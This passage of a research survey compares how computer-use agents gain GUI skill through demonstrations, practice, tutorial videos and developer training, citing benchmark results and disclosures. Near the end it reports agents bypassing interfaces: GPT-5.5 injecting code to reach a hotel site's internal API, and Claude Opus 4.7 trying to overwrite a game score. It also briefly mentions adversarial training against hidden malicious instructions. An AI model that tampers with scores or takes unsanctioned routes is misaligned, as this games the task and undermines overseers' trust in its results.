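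The gains were larger still in a study from Tsinghua University and the company Z.AI. Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SCALECUA*, adjusted the difficulty of the tasks to the learner. When the model failed, their system found the first step where the run went off course and split the task into easier ones. When it succeeded, the system could join related tasks into a harder one. It also chose tasks by how often the model currently solved them. A task with success rate p got the weight

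w = exp(−(p − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.25²))

A task that the model solved half the time had a weight of 1, while one that it solved 10% or 90% of the time had a weight of about 0.28. Most of the model's practice was therefore on tasks where success and failure were both common.

Training on nearly 3,000 tasks raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on OSWorld from 41.8% to 68.7%. Without the generated tasks, the model scored 43.9%. Choosing tasks uniformly instead of by difficulty lowered the score by 5.0 points, and leaving out the tasks built from the model's own runs lowered it by 4.1.

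Lv's and Sun's groups both started from Qwen3.5-9B and measured almost the same score before training. Training on AgentNet's demonstrations then added 0.8 points, while practice added 26.9. The amounts of data are hard to compare because a model attempts each practice task many times. Practice also had an advantage unrelated to method, since Lv and colleagues generated tasks for all ten of OSWorld's application groups, while AgentNet covers a much wider range of software. Even so, the difference in gains is too large to dismiss.

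A model can still improve by imitating its own successes. Xue and colleagues broke down EvoCUA-32B's 15.7-point gain over its base, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, by stage. A better set of actions, which included holding down Shift while clicking, added 4.8 points. Training on about 1,000 starter trajectories added 2.6, imitating the model's own successful runs added 3.1, and learning from its failures added 3.2. A second round of the last two steps added 1.9.

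EvoCUA's training compares a failed run with a successful one to find the first wrong action, and the model learns to prefer the right action at that step. It also learns to stop after a wrong action, describe the unexpected screen and plan a repair.

EvoCUA's preference training used stored runs. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvoCUA-1.5* that stored runs can't capture how each action changes the screen and the options for recovery, so the newer model learns while it acts. It scored 63.2% on OSWorld-Verified, 6.5 points more than EvoCUA-32B. Part of that gain may come from better tasks and task selection, which changed at the same time.

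The table compares the main results on OSWorld and OSWorld-Verified. Step limits and harnesses differ between studies.

| Starting model | Main training added | Amount | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Human demonstrations with written reasoning | About 40,000 recordings | 3.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | The same, plus runs by o3 and Jedi | More recordings, plus 8,000 runs | 5.0% | 45.0% |
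| Qwen3.5-9B with video and sound | Human demonstrations | 22,625 recordings | 42.7% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | Own successes and failures | Tens of thousands of tasks | 41.0% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Reinforcement learning after imitation | 10,858 tasks | 54.5% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Reinforcement learning | 10,858 tasks | 62.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Reinforcement learning at adjusted difficulty | Nearly 3,000 tasks | 33.9% | 67.7% |
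| Qwen3.5-9B | Reinforcement learning at adjusted difficulty | Nearly 3,000 tasks | 41.8% | 68.7% |

### How much practice, and in how many programs

More practice tasks help, but with diminishing returns in at least one study. When Xue and colleagues trained OpenCUA-72B to imitate its own successful runs, 20,000 training samples added 2.6 points, 226,000 added 6.8, and a million added 8.1. Each doubling of the data added about 1.2 points up to 226,000 samples and about 0.6 after that. The training rounds also differed in other ways, and Xue and colleagues attribute part of the slowdown to noise in the data, such as needless steps in successful runs.

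CUA-Gym shows no such limit yet. Wang, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks from the same starting point. The largest set gave the highest score, which was still rising when training ended.

They also tested whether variety matters apart from quantity, this time by training copies of the model to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.6. One copy learned from 3,000 runs in 10 web applications, another from 3,000 runs in 80, and a third from 6,000 runs in 80. Going from 10 applications to 80 helped modestly, and doubling the number of runs helped considerably more. Wang, Lu and colleagues conclude that more runs can't make up for a lack of variety. The experiment can't support that, because no copy learned from 6,000 runs in 10 applications. If anything, quantity mattered more over the range they tested.

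The choice of applications may matter more than either. Training on nearly 3,000 tasks aimed at OSWorld's own applications raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score by 27 points, while training on almost 11,000 tasks spread over more than 80 environments raised a larger model's score by 8. The larger model started from a higher score, and the training methods differed, so the task mix is only one possible reason for the difference in gains.

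### Learning from video

Millions of software tutorials are online, but the videos don't come with a record of the clicks and keystrokes they show. Lu, Xu and colleagues recovered these actions in stages. They first gathered 55,000 videos, about 10,000 hours, and used a cursor detector to cut out presentations and talking heads. A model then marked when each click, drag, scroll or burst of typing began and ended. A second model used each marked segment to identify details such as where the click landed or what the person typed. Finally, GPT-5 wrote a reason for each action, based on the screens before and after it and on what the presenter was saying.

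The method still needs labelled recordings, but fewer of them. Both action-finding models learned from OpenCUA's recordings, in which the time and position of every click are known. Once trained, they turned 39,000 videos into 1.52 million steps without further human labelling.

Lu and colleagues tested the result on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 4.5% on OSWorld. Training on labelled human demonstrations alone raised the score to 9.3%. Training on the video data before the demonstrations raised it to 15.8%, although that score appears to include extra computation at test time, judging by the chart of results. On AgentNetBench, a single-step test that gives a cleaner comparison, the model chose the right action 38.5% of the time before training, 64.1% after training on the demonstrations, and 69.3% after training on both the video data and the demonstrations.

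Video therefore added something that the labelled data had not supplied, but a larger training effort produced a higher score. OpenCUA-7B, which started from the same model, reached 26.6% after training on human recordings, click targets and a large amount of general data.

Sun and colleagues use video differently. Their agent watches a tutorial, including the spoken explanation, and writes itself a guide. To train this skill, they had the model write nine guides for each video and rewarded each guide by how likely it made the actions that a person had recorded for the same task:

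r = (1/T) Σ log π(a_t | task, screens so far, earlier actions, guide)

Here a_t is the person's action at step t, T is the number of steps, and π is the probability the agent gives that action. A guide that sounds sensible scores no higher unless it helps predict what the person did.

When the agent faces a new task, it first tries without a tutorial. It then watches a video of its attempt and scores it. If the score is too low, it tries again with a tutorial, up to three attempts in all. With this procedure, the agent scored 50.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a 22% relative improvement over Qwen3.5-9B. Some of that improvement came from having more attempts. The version trained only on demonstrations scored 45.7% with three attempts, so the tutorials and the training in using them added 4.3 points, or about 16 tasks.

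Action sequences extracted from videos raised the original Qwen3.5-9B's score from 41.2% to 44.0%. They helped this newer model at least as much as AgentNet's human demonstrations, although neither helped much.

### Tutorials, predictions and exploration

A guide supplies knowledge without changing the model's weights, so it could replace some training. It seems most useful when the model lacks that knowledge. Guides from Sun and colleagues' model raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's OSWorld score by a relative 10%, with the same system of repeated attempts. But GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing when Zhou and colleagues told it which menus to use.

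A world model, which predicts the screen that will follow an action, might replace some practice by letting the agent simulate an action before taking it. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) found that it adds little once the agent has a tutorial. This may be because the two supply much the same information. A tutorial on exporting a file, for example, already shows which window should open next, so the agent learns nothing new from a prediction of that window. Under the study's instructions for checking an action, a simulated result can mark the action as feasible, but only a real screenshot can verify that it worked. A world model might be more useful in software that has no tutorial.

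*OSExpert* (2026) lets the agent explore a program on its own. The agent learns small, precise actions, combines them into longer procedures, and keeps track of what it cannot yet do. It can then plan later tasks from the skills it has collected instead of working everything out again. This exploration substitutes for human recordings but hardly for interaction, since the agent explores a program by operating it.

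Interaction data generated by a strong model raise a similar problem. CUA-Gym used runs by Claude, and OpenCUA-72B learned from runs by o3. A small agent can learn this way without any person recording a task. Such experiments show that skill can pass from one model to another, but not whether the stronger model needed practice to acquire it.

### Programs absent from training

If practice teaches general computer skill, gains should carry over to software that the model has not practised in. The evidence is mixed.

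EvoCUA-32B seems to keep most of its gain on another operating system. On WindowsAgentArena, it scored 56.5%, compared with 42.9% for its base model, according to the project page by Xue and colleagues. That gain of 13.6 points is nearly as large as the 15.7-point gain on Ubuntu. However, the Windows benchmark shares several open-source programs with OSWorld, so EvoCUA may already have been trained on the same menus. The scaling runs in *OpenCUA* suggest that familiarity with the test environment matters. Models trained on Ubuntu recordings did better on OSWorld, and those trained on Windows and Mac recordings did better on the Windows tests, although each kind of recording helped with both.

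CUA-Gym offers a stricter test, because none of its 94 imitation web applications copies a WebArena site. After training, the smaller model's WebArena score rose from 40.8% to 44.5% and the larger one's from 54.0% to 56.0%. The smaller model's gain was about half as large as its gain on OSWorld, and the larger model's was about a fifth as large. The larger model's WebArena gain amounts to 16 of 812 tasks and could be due to chance, since each model was trained only once.

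Lv and colleagues did not test unfamiliar programs, so it is unknown how much of the 27-point gain would carry over to a program the model had never used. They also report 54.0% on ScienceBoard, slightly above Claude Opus 4.6 at 52.7%, but their generated tasks also cover all six of that benchmark's fields. They leave Windows and Macs to later work.

Better tests are now possible because adding a program takes little work. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), one AI agent writes setup scripts that install a program and fill it with realistic data. It submits screenshots and logs as evidence, and a second agent checks them and sends back corrections. CUA-Gym's comparison of datasets lists 7,277 tasks in 193 environments for this method. Qwen-CUA's lead over Qwen3.7 across 97 of these programs is the broadest sign so far that GUI training carries over, though its thinking mode may explain part of that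 lead. A sharper test would be to train a model on half of the programs and report scores only for the other half.

### New skill, or better use of old skill?

These experiments can be read as showing either that a model has to operate software to become good at it, or that general training already supplies most of what the model needs and interaction data mainly teach the model to use it. *WebFactory* (2026) argues for the second reading, that a little data can turn what a language model already knows into skill on the web.

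Several results fit that view. Xue and colleagues needed only about 1,000 starter trajectories, and found that a larger starter set made the model harder to improve later. A better set of actions, which adds no knowledge of any program, accounted for nearly a third of EvoCUA's gain. Reinforcement learning also builds on what the model can sometimes do. Before training, Lv and colleagues removed tasks that the model solved less than about 10% of the time. Models can have plenty of this inconsistent ability to build on. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 version of OpenCUA completed 18.4% of OSWorld tasks in a single try, but 39.2% in at least one of 16 tries.

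Giving both models many tries also tests more directly whether training adds skill or only makes a model more reliable. If it only improves reliability, the untrained model should catch up. Xue and colleagues found that it didn't. EvoCUA-32B's lead was largest, at 4.9 points, with 16 tries, which would suggest new skill. But the final model leads by more than 15 points with one try, so the comparison probably used an earlier version, and the final model might behave differently.

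SCALECUA's results also suggest that practice does more than refine the skills a model already has. Its two Qwen models started 8 points apart and finished 1 point apart, and GLM-4.6V-Flash, from another developer, finished within about 2 points of both. Their shared practice seems to have mattered more than their different starting points. There is also no sharp line between bringing out a skill and building a new one. When the system splits a task that the model always fails into parts that it sometimes completes, the model can combine its existing abilities into one it did not have before.

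The case for practice is strong for small models on either reading, because no other change in these experiments raised a recent small model's score from about 40% to almost 70%. The case is weaker for general models. The untrained Qwen3.5-9B scores about 41%, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an earlier model eight times its size, scored 5%. Part of that rise may come from better handling of the action format, but whatever Alibaba changed in its general training improved computer use nearly as much as the whole OpenCUA recipe. If the change included large amounts of interaction data, the newer model's starting score also results from GUI training.

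## What developers say about how general models learn computer use

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all trained models to operate interfaces and now offer computer use in their main general models. In their published accounts, the companies don't say how much interface training the current models received. A high score for a Claude, GPT or Gemini model therefore can't show that interaction data are unnecessary.

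### Anthropic's few simple programs

Anthropic taught computer use to a general model from the start. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) presents it as a new ability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in public beta from 22 October 2024. Anthropic's companion article, *Developing a computer use model*, describes how the company trained Claude to interpret the screen and carry out tasks with software tools, keeping it off the internet during training for safety. The researchers were surprised by how quickly Claude generalized from training on "a few pieces of simple software, such as a calculator and a text editor". Claude also retried tasks when it ran into obstacles. The researchers had to train it to count pixels accurately, because a model without that skill has trouble giving mouse commands.

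Anthropic's results are the best evidence from any of the three developers that a little interface training can substantially improve a strong general model's computer use. Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld, where the programs are much more complicated than a calculator, while the next-best model that worked from screenshots scored 7.7%. Anthropic described computer use as mainly a way for a model to apply cognitive skills it already has. This is close to the view that interaction data mostly help a model use its existing abilities rather than give it new ones.

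Anthropic's 2024 account doesn't show that Claude could have managed without interface training, since it gives no score for an untrained version. "A few pieces" also refers to the number of programs rather than training examples, and a model can make a very large number of attempts in one text editor. The 2024 Claude failed 85% of the OSWorld tasks and could not yet drag. Claude Fable 5 later reached 86.0% on the corrected benchmark, but the 2024 account doesn't imply that this model learned from as little training. The sudden improvement in dragging between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 suggests that Anthropic went on to train specific interface skills.

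### OpenAI's separate model

OpenAI started with a separate model for computer use, which it introduced in January 2025. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model as combining GPT-4o's vision with reasoning learned through reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), supervised learning on specialized data taught the model to read a screen and click accurately, and reinforcement learning taught it to reason, correct errors and adapt to unexpected events. The training data included public datasets, material from the web, and demonstrations in which human trainers solved tasks on a computer.

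The training evidently made a large difference. OpenAI reported 38.1% on OSWorld, while GPT-4o alone completed 5.0% of tasks in Xie and colleagues' test. The harnesses differed, and the reinforcement learning may have improved the model's reasoning in general, so we can't attribute the whole gap to interface practice. But a later result strengthens the case that the training helped. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) moved its Operator product to a version of o3 and left the developer version on GPT-4o. The computer-use-preview model was therefore built on an older model than o3, yet it beat o3 on the July 2025 leaderboard.

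OpenAI's agent performed unevenly outside familiar software. When asked to format text in an online HTML editor, it succeeded in four of ten attempts. OpenAI says the agent struggles with interfaces it rarely used during training. In another trial, it had to find a London concert hall on a booking site. It succeeded in three of ten attempts with an ordinary request, and in eight of ten when the request gave exact hours and told it to check the filters. Ten attempts is a small sample, but both trials suggest that the agent lacked knowledge of particular sites, which weakens the case for treating the rapid generalization Anthropic describes as a general rule.

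A result in the system card also suggests why a developer might want one model for everything. GPT-4o created a Bitcoin wallet in 86% of runs, while Operator, which OpenAI had trained from GPT-4o, did so in 10%. Operator tended to read long strings such as wallet addresses off the screen and retype them with mistakes, when it could have copied them or sent them to a file. A model good at both commands and clicking could have avoided these mistakes.

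OpenAI merged its computer-use and general models in stages. It added computer use to its chatbot in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, the team's codename for the computer-use part was "World of Bits 2", after a 2017 OpenAI paper on training agents for web tasks by imitation and reinforcement learning. Greyling reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.4 Computer Use Agent* that by March 2026 the main model, GPT-5.4, could use computers natively. "Native" means that a developer doesn't need a second model to control the screen, but the term doesn't indicate how GPT-5.4 learned to control it.

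### Google's separate model

Google took the same route a few months later. Its *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (October 2025) describes a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra post-training (training after pre-training) to improve its control of interfaces. Google optimized the model for web browsers and did not yet support using it to control a whole desktop. The card compares it with two general Claude models and OpenAI's GUI-trained agent.

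| Benchmark and tester | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web, Browserbase | 65.7% | 44.3% | 61.0% | 55.0% |
| WebVoyager, Browserbase | 79.9% | 61.0% | 69.4% | 71.4% |
| Online-Mind2Web, official leaderboard | 69.0% | 61.3% | – | – |
| WebVoyager, official leaderboard | 88.9% | 87.0% | – | – |
| AndroidWorld, Google DeepMind | 69.7% | – | 62.1% | 56.0% |

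Google's model came first in every row, including the phone benchmark AndroidWorld, although its training had concentrated on browsers. This is some evidence that interface skill carries over between types of device. However, the card has no scores for the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it is unclear how much the extra training added. Scores also depend heavily on who runs the test. OpenAI's agent scored 17 points lower on Online-Mind2Web in Browserbase's runs than on the official leaderboard, and 26 points lower on WebVoyager.

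Eight months later, *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Quiros, 2026) announced computer use as a built-in tool in Google's main model line. Google had previously offered it only as a standalone model. The only training detail in the announcement is that Google used "targeted adversarial training for computer use" to make the model resist malicious instructions hidden in what it reads. So at least some of Gemini 3.5 Flash's training was specific to computer use. Google does not say whether it also trained the model on the data it had used for the standalone version.

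### What the training summaries leave out

Since August 2026, the European Union has enforced a rule requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is the most useful of these documents here because OpenAI also applies it to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. That would include GPT-6.2 Astra if OpenAI counts it as the same model.

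OpenAI does not mention interface recordings or simulated software anywhere in the summary. Several of its categories could contain them:

- OpenAI and its vendors create data for "a wide variety of tasks", and experienced professionals helped to produce examples of real knowledge work. A recording of an accountant using a spreadsheet would fit this description, but so would the finished spreadsheet.
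- OpenAI may train on users' interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, subject to their privacy settings. Codex can operate a computer, so these interactions could include real trajectories.
- GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated synthetic data. All three could already use a computer and could have passed on the skill. OpenAI's examples of what such data are for include coding and multimodal understanding, but not computer use.
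- The training data include more than a million hours of video, some of it instructional. OpenAI used the video partly in the form of captions and transcripts, which would tell the model what a presenter said about a menu but not where the pointer went.

OpenAI also states that GPT-6 Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, which rules out the possibility that the company made it by adding general training to its old computer-use agent. On the launch page, OpenAI writes that the model "pairs advances in computer use with targeted training for professional environments". This suggests that OpenAI trained the model in workplace software, though "environments" could also mean offices.

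The other two developers disclose no more. Anthropic names computer use among the areas where Claude Opus 5 improved most, but the system card's sections on training data, crowd workers and usage policy are so short that all three begin on the same page. Google told Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models that its post-training data included "tool-use data", which may cover computer use, since Google's developer software offers computer use as a tool. The center's *Google Transparency Report* scores Google zero on disclosing how it acquires data.

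AIAL, an AI accountability research group in Ireland, also found the European summaries thin. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* grades them from A+ to F. GPT-6 Astra's summary received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Claude Fable 5.1's received C and D+, and Gemini 3 Pro's received C+ and C. The group found no summary for 46 models that it thinks need one, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, which account for many of the general models' scores on web and desktop tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 don't appear in any of its lists. Even summaries with better grades might not explain much about how models learn computer use, because the official template has questions about where data came from, mainly for the benefit of copyright holders, but none about which skills the data were meant to teach.

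Testing a model on something it can't have practised is a partial way around this silence. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar games whose rules it has to discover by acting. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, using its own harness. The benchmark's organizers found that the model needed fewer actions than their human baseline on 96% of levels. A general model can therefore learn at least some new interactive environments on the spot. But the games are far simpler than office software, and Astra may have become good at exploring them through earlier practice in other environments.

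### Buying recordings and practice software

Companies that sell training material provide indirect evidence. *Agentic AI*, a sales page from the data supplier Appen, offers "golden trajectories", in which experts complete tasks step by step, including tasks on the web. Appen recommends that models imitate these before reinforcement learning begins, the same order that the Qwen Team and Yutori used. The company also designs practice environments with tasks and reward functions. SiliconANGLE's *Patronus AI's debuts Generative Simulators to support continuous evolution and improvement* (2025) describes a start-up whose simulated worlds create new tasks and rules while an agent trains, so that the agent doesn't run out of things to learn.

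Such offers show that suppliers expect demand for interaction data, but not who buys it or how much they spend. OpenAI says in its training summary that it gets private datasets from third parties and pays vendors to create data, but it doesn't name the vendors or describe the products. An unknown share of that spending may go to coding tasks or written answers rather than interaction data.

Anthropic owns a patent, *Generation of agentic trajectories for training artificial intelligence agents* (Zarkesh, Lukyantseva, Bavishi and colleagues, 2025), that describes a program for recording what a user does in an interface. When the user clicks Edit beside an address, for example, the program intercepts the click, saves the state of the page before anything changes, and translates the click into a command that a machine could repeat. The saved page and the command form one training example, with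 the page as the input and the command as the correct output. Users can also add their thoughts or hints. The method closely resembles the recorder used to collect OpenCUA's data.

The patent shows that Anthropic holds the rights to a way of collecting interaction data, but it contains no evidence that Anthropic used this method for any Claude model. The patent builds on earlier filings, with titles such as "Adept Recorder", from the start-up Adept, which was developing its own agents.

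### A passing stage or a lasting class?

OpenAI and Google have both merged their separate computer-use models into their general models, which supports the view that separate models were a passing stage. OpenAI did so with GPT-5.4, about 14 months after launching its separate model, and Google did so after eight months. Anthropic's computer-use feature is no longer experimental either. Developers can now add the mouse and keyboard tools to an ordinary request to Claude Opus 5.5, without the marker that beta features need. For a customer, one model that can read a contract, write a script and fill in a form is simpler than two models that have to hand work to each other.

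The other view is that GUI-trained models will last because they can be smaller, cheaper or open. Holo3 and Navigator n2 come close to much larger models on desktop tasks at a fraction of the price, and Alibaba still trains Qwen-CUA as a separate model although it has a capable general one. Google once made a similar case, when Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) advertised the lowest latency of the models compared, at roughly 225 seconds on Online-Mind2Web tasks. A company with unusual in-house software can also train an open model on that software and run it on its own machines. This could be worth more than a few points on a public benchmark, given how OpenAI's agent struggled with unfamiliar interfaces.

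Low prices alone may not protect specialist models. Google built computer use into Flash, its cheaper line of general models, and Gemini 3.8 Flash is already close to n2 on OSWorld 2.0. If it catches up, the remaining reasons to choose a GUI-trained model will be openness and the freedom to retrain it. Even if separate computer-use models disappear, interface training may continue, because the general models that replace them may be trained on the same data.

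### Are larger models a dead end?

In *Computer use is far from solved* (July 2026), the start-up Steelman Labs rejects the way the leading developers build both kinds of agent. It cites the best scores at the time, 20.6% full completion on OSWorld 2.0 and 26.2% on Agents' Last Exam, another set of hard agent tasks. It argues that developers have responded to such results with larger models and more tokens, a direction it calls "a dead end".

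Steelman Labs observes that agents often avoid the on-screen interface. Asked to book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 inserted code into the page, found the site's internal programming interface and sent the reservation there directly. In a task that involved playing a game, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to overwrite the score. Steelman Labs argues that agents take these detours, which are harder than the clicks they replace, because they can't operate an interface at a human level. As evidence it cites WebGames, a set of simple web tasks that require ordinary reactions and motor control. People succeed more than 95% of the time and models lag far behind, and according to Steelman Labs the gap doesn't narrow with more tokens or parameters. The company proposes using a large model to plan and a separate, fast model to watch the screen and control the mouse. It is building such a fast model, so it has a commercial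 interest in the argument.

Scores published since then suggest that progress has continued. On OSWorld 2.0, Muse Spark 1.3 has completed 32.0% of the workflows under the ordinary rules, about 12 percentage points more than the best agent in July. On Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI lists 48.7% for Claude Fable 5, 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 55.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra. All four are so far above 26.2% that a difference in setup or scoring may explain part of the jump, but Astra's 5.7-point lead over Sol comes from the same table. Astra also scored higher than Sol on OSWorld 2.0 in about half the time, so that improvement didn't depend on longer runs.

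A weaker version of the argument could still be true despite these gains. OpenAI attributes Astra's abilities to advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and mentions targeted training for professional work. If practice with software produced much of the improvement, Steelman Labs was right that model size and token count were not enough, but it mistakenly assumed that developers were relying on them alone.

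Steelman Labs' diagnosis also has problems. It says agents bypassed the interface on most OSWorld 2.0 tasks, but XLANG Lab analyzed GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and put the share at about a third. Bypassing the interface doesn't always hurt performance either, since StateAct raised Opus 4.8's score while working mostly in code. Steelman Labs also complains that agents spend most of their actions on seeing and clicking, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that they mostly avoid the interface. Part of that "seeing" is extracting information, such as the amount on a receipt, which an agent would have to do even with perfect mouse control.

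The point about reaction time is stronger. An agent that looks at one screenshot per turn can miss what happens between screenshots. Anthropic gave the same warning in 2024, when it compared Claude's view of the screen to a flipbook. The newer scores barely reflect this weakness, because only six OSWorld 2.0 tasks have displays that keep changing.

It is unknown whether a separate control model would fix this. In 2025, GPT-4o was bad at clicking, and pairing it with Jedi worked well. But StateAct did much worse on long tasks when the smaller SFR-CUA handled the screen. SFR-CUA also works from screenshots, so the StateAct experiment doesn't test a fast controller that watches the screen continuously. Steelman Labs shows its controller in a demonstration video, without benchmark scores.
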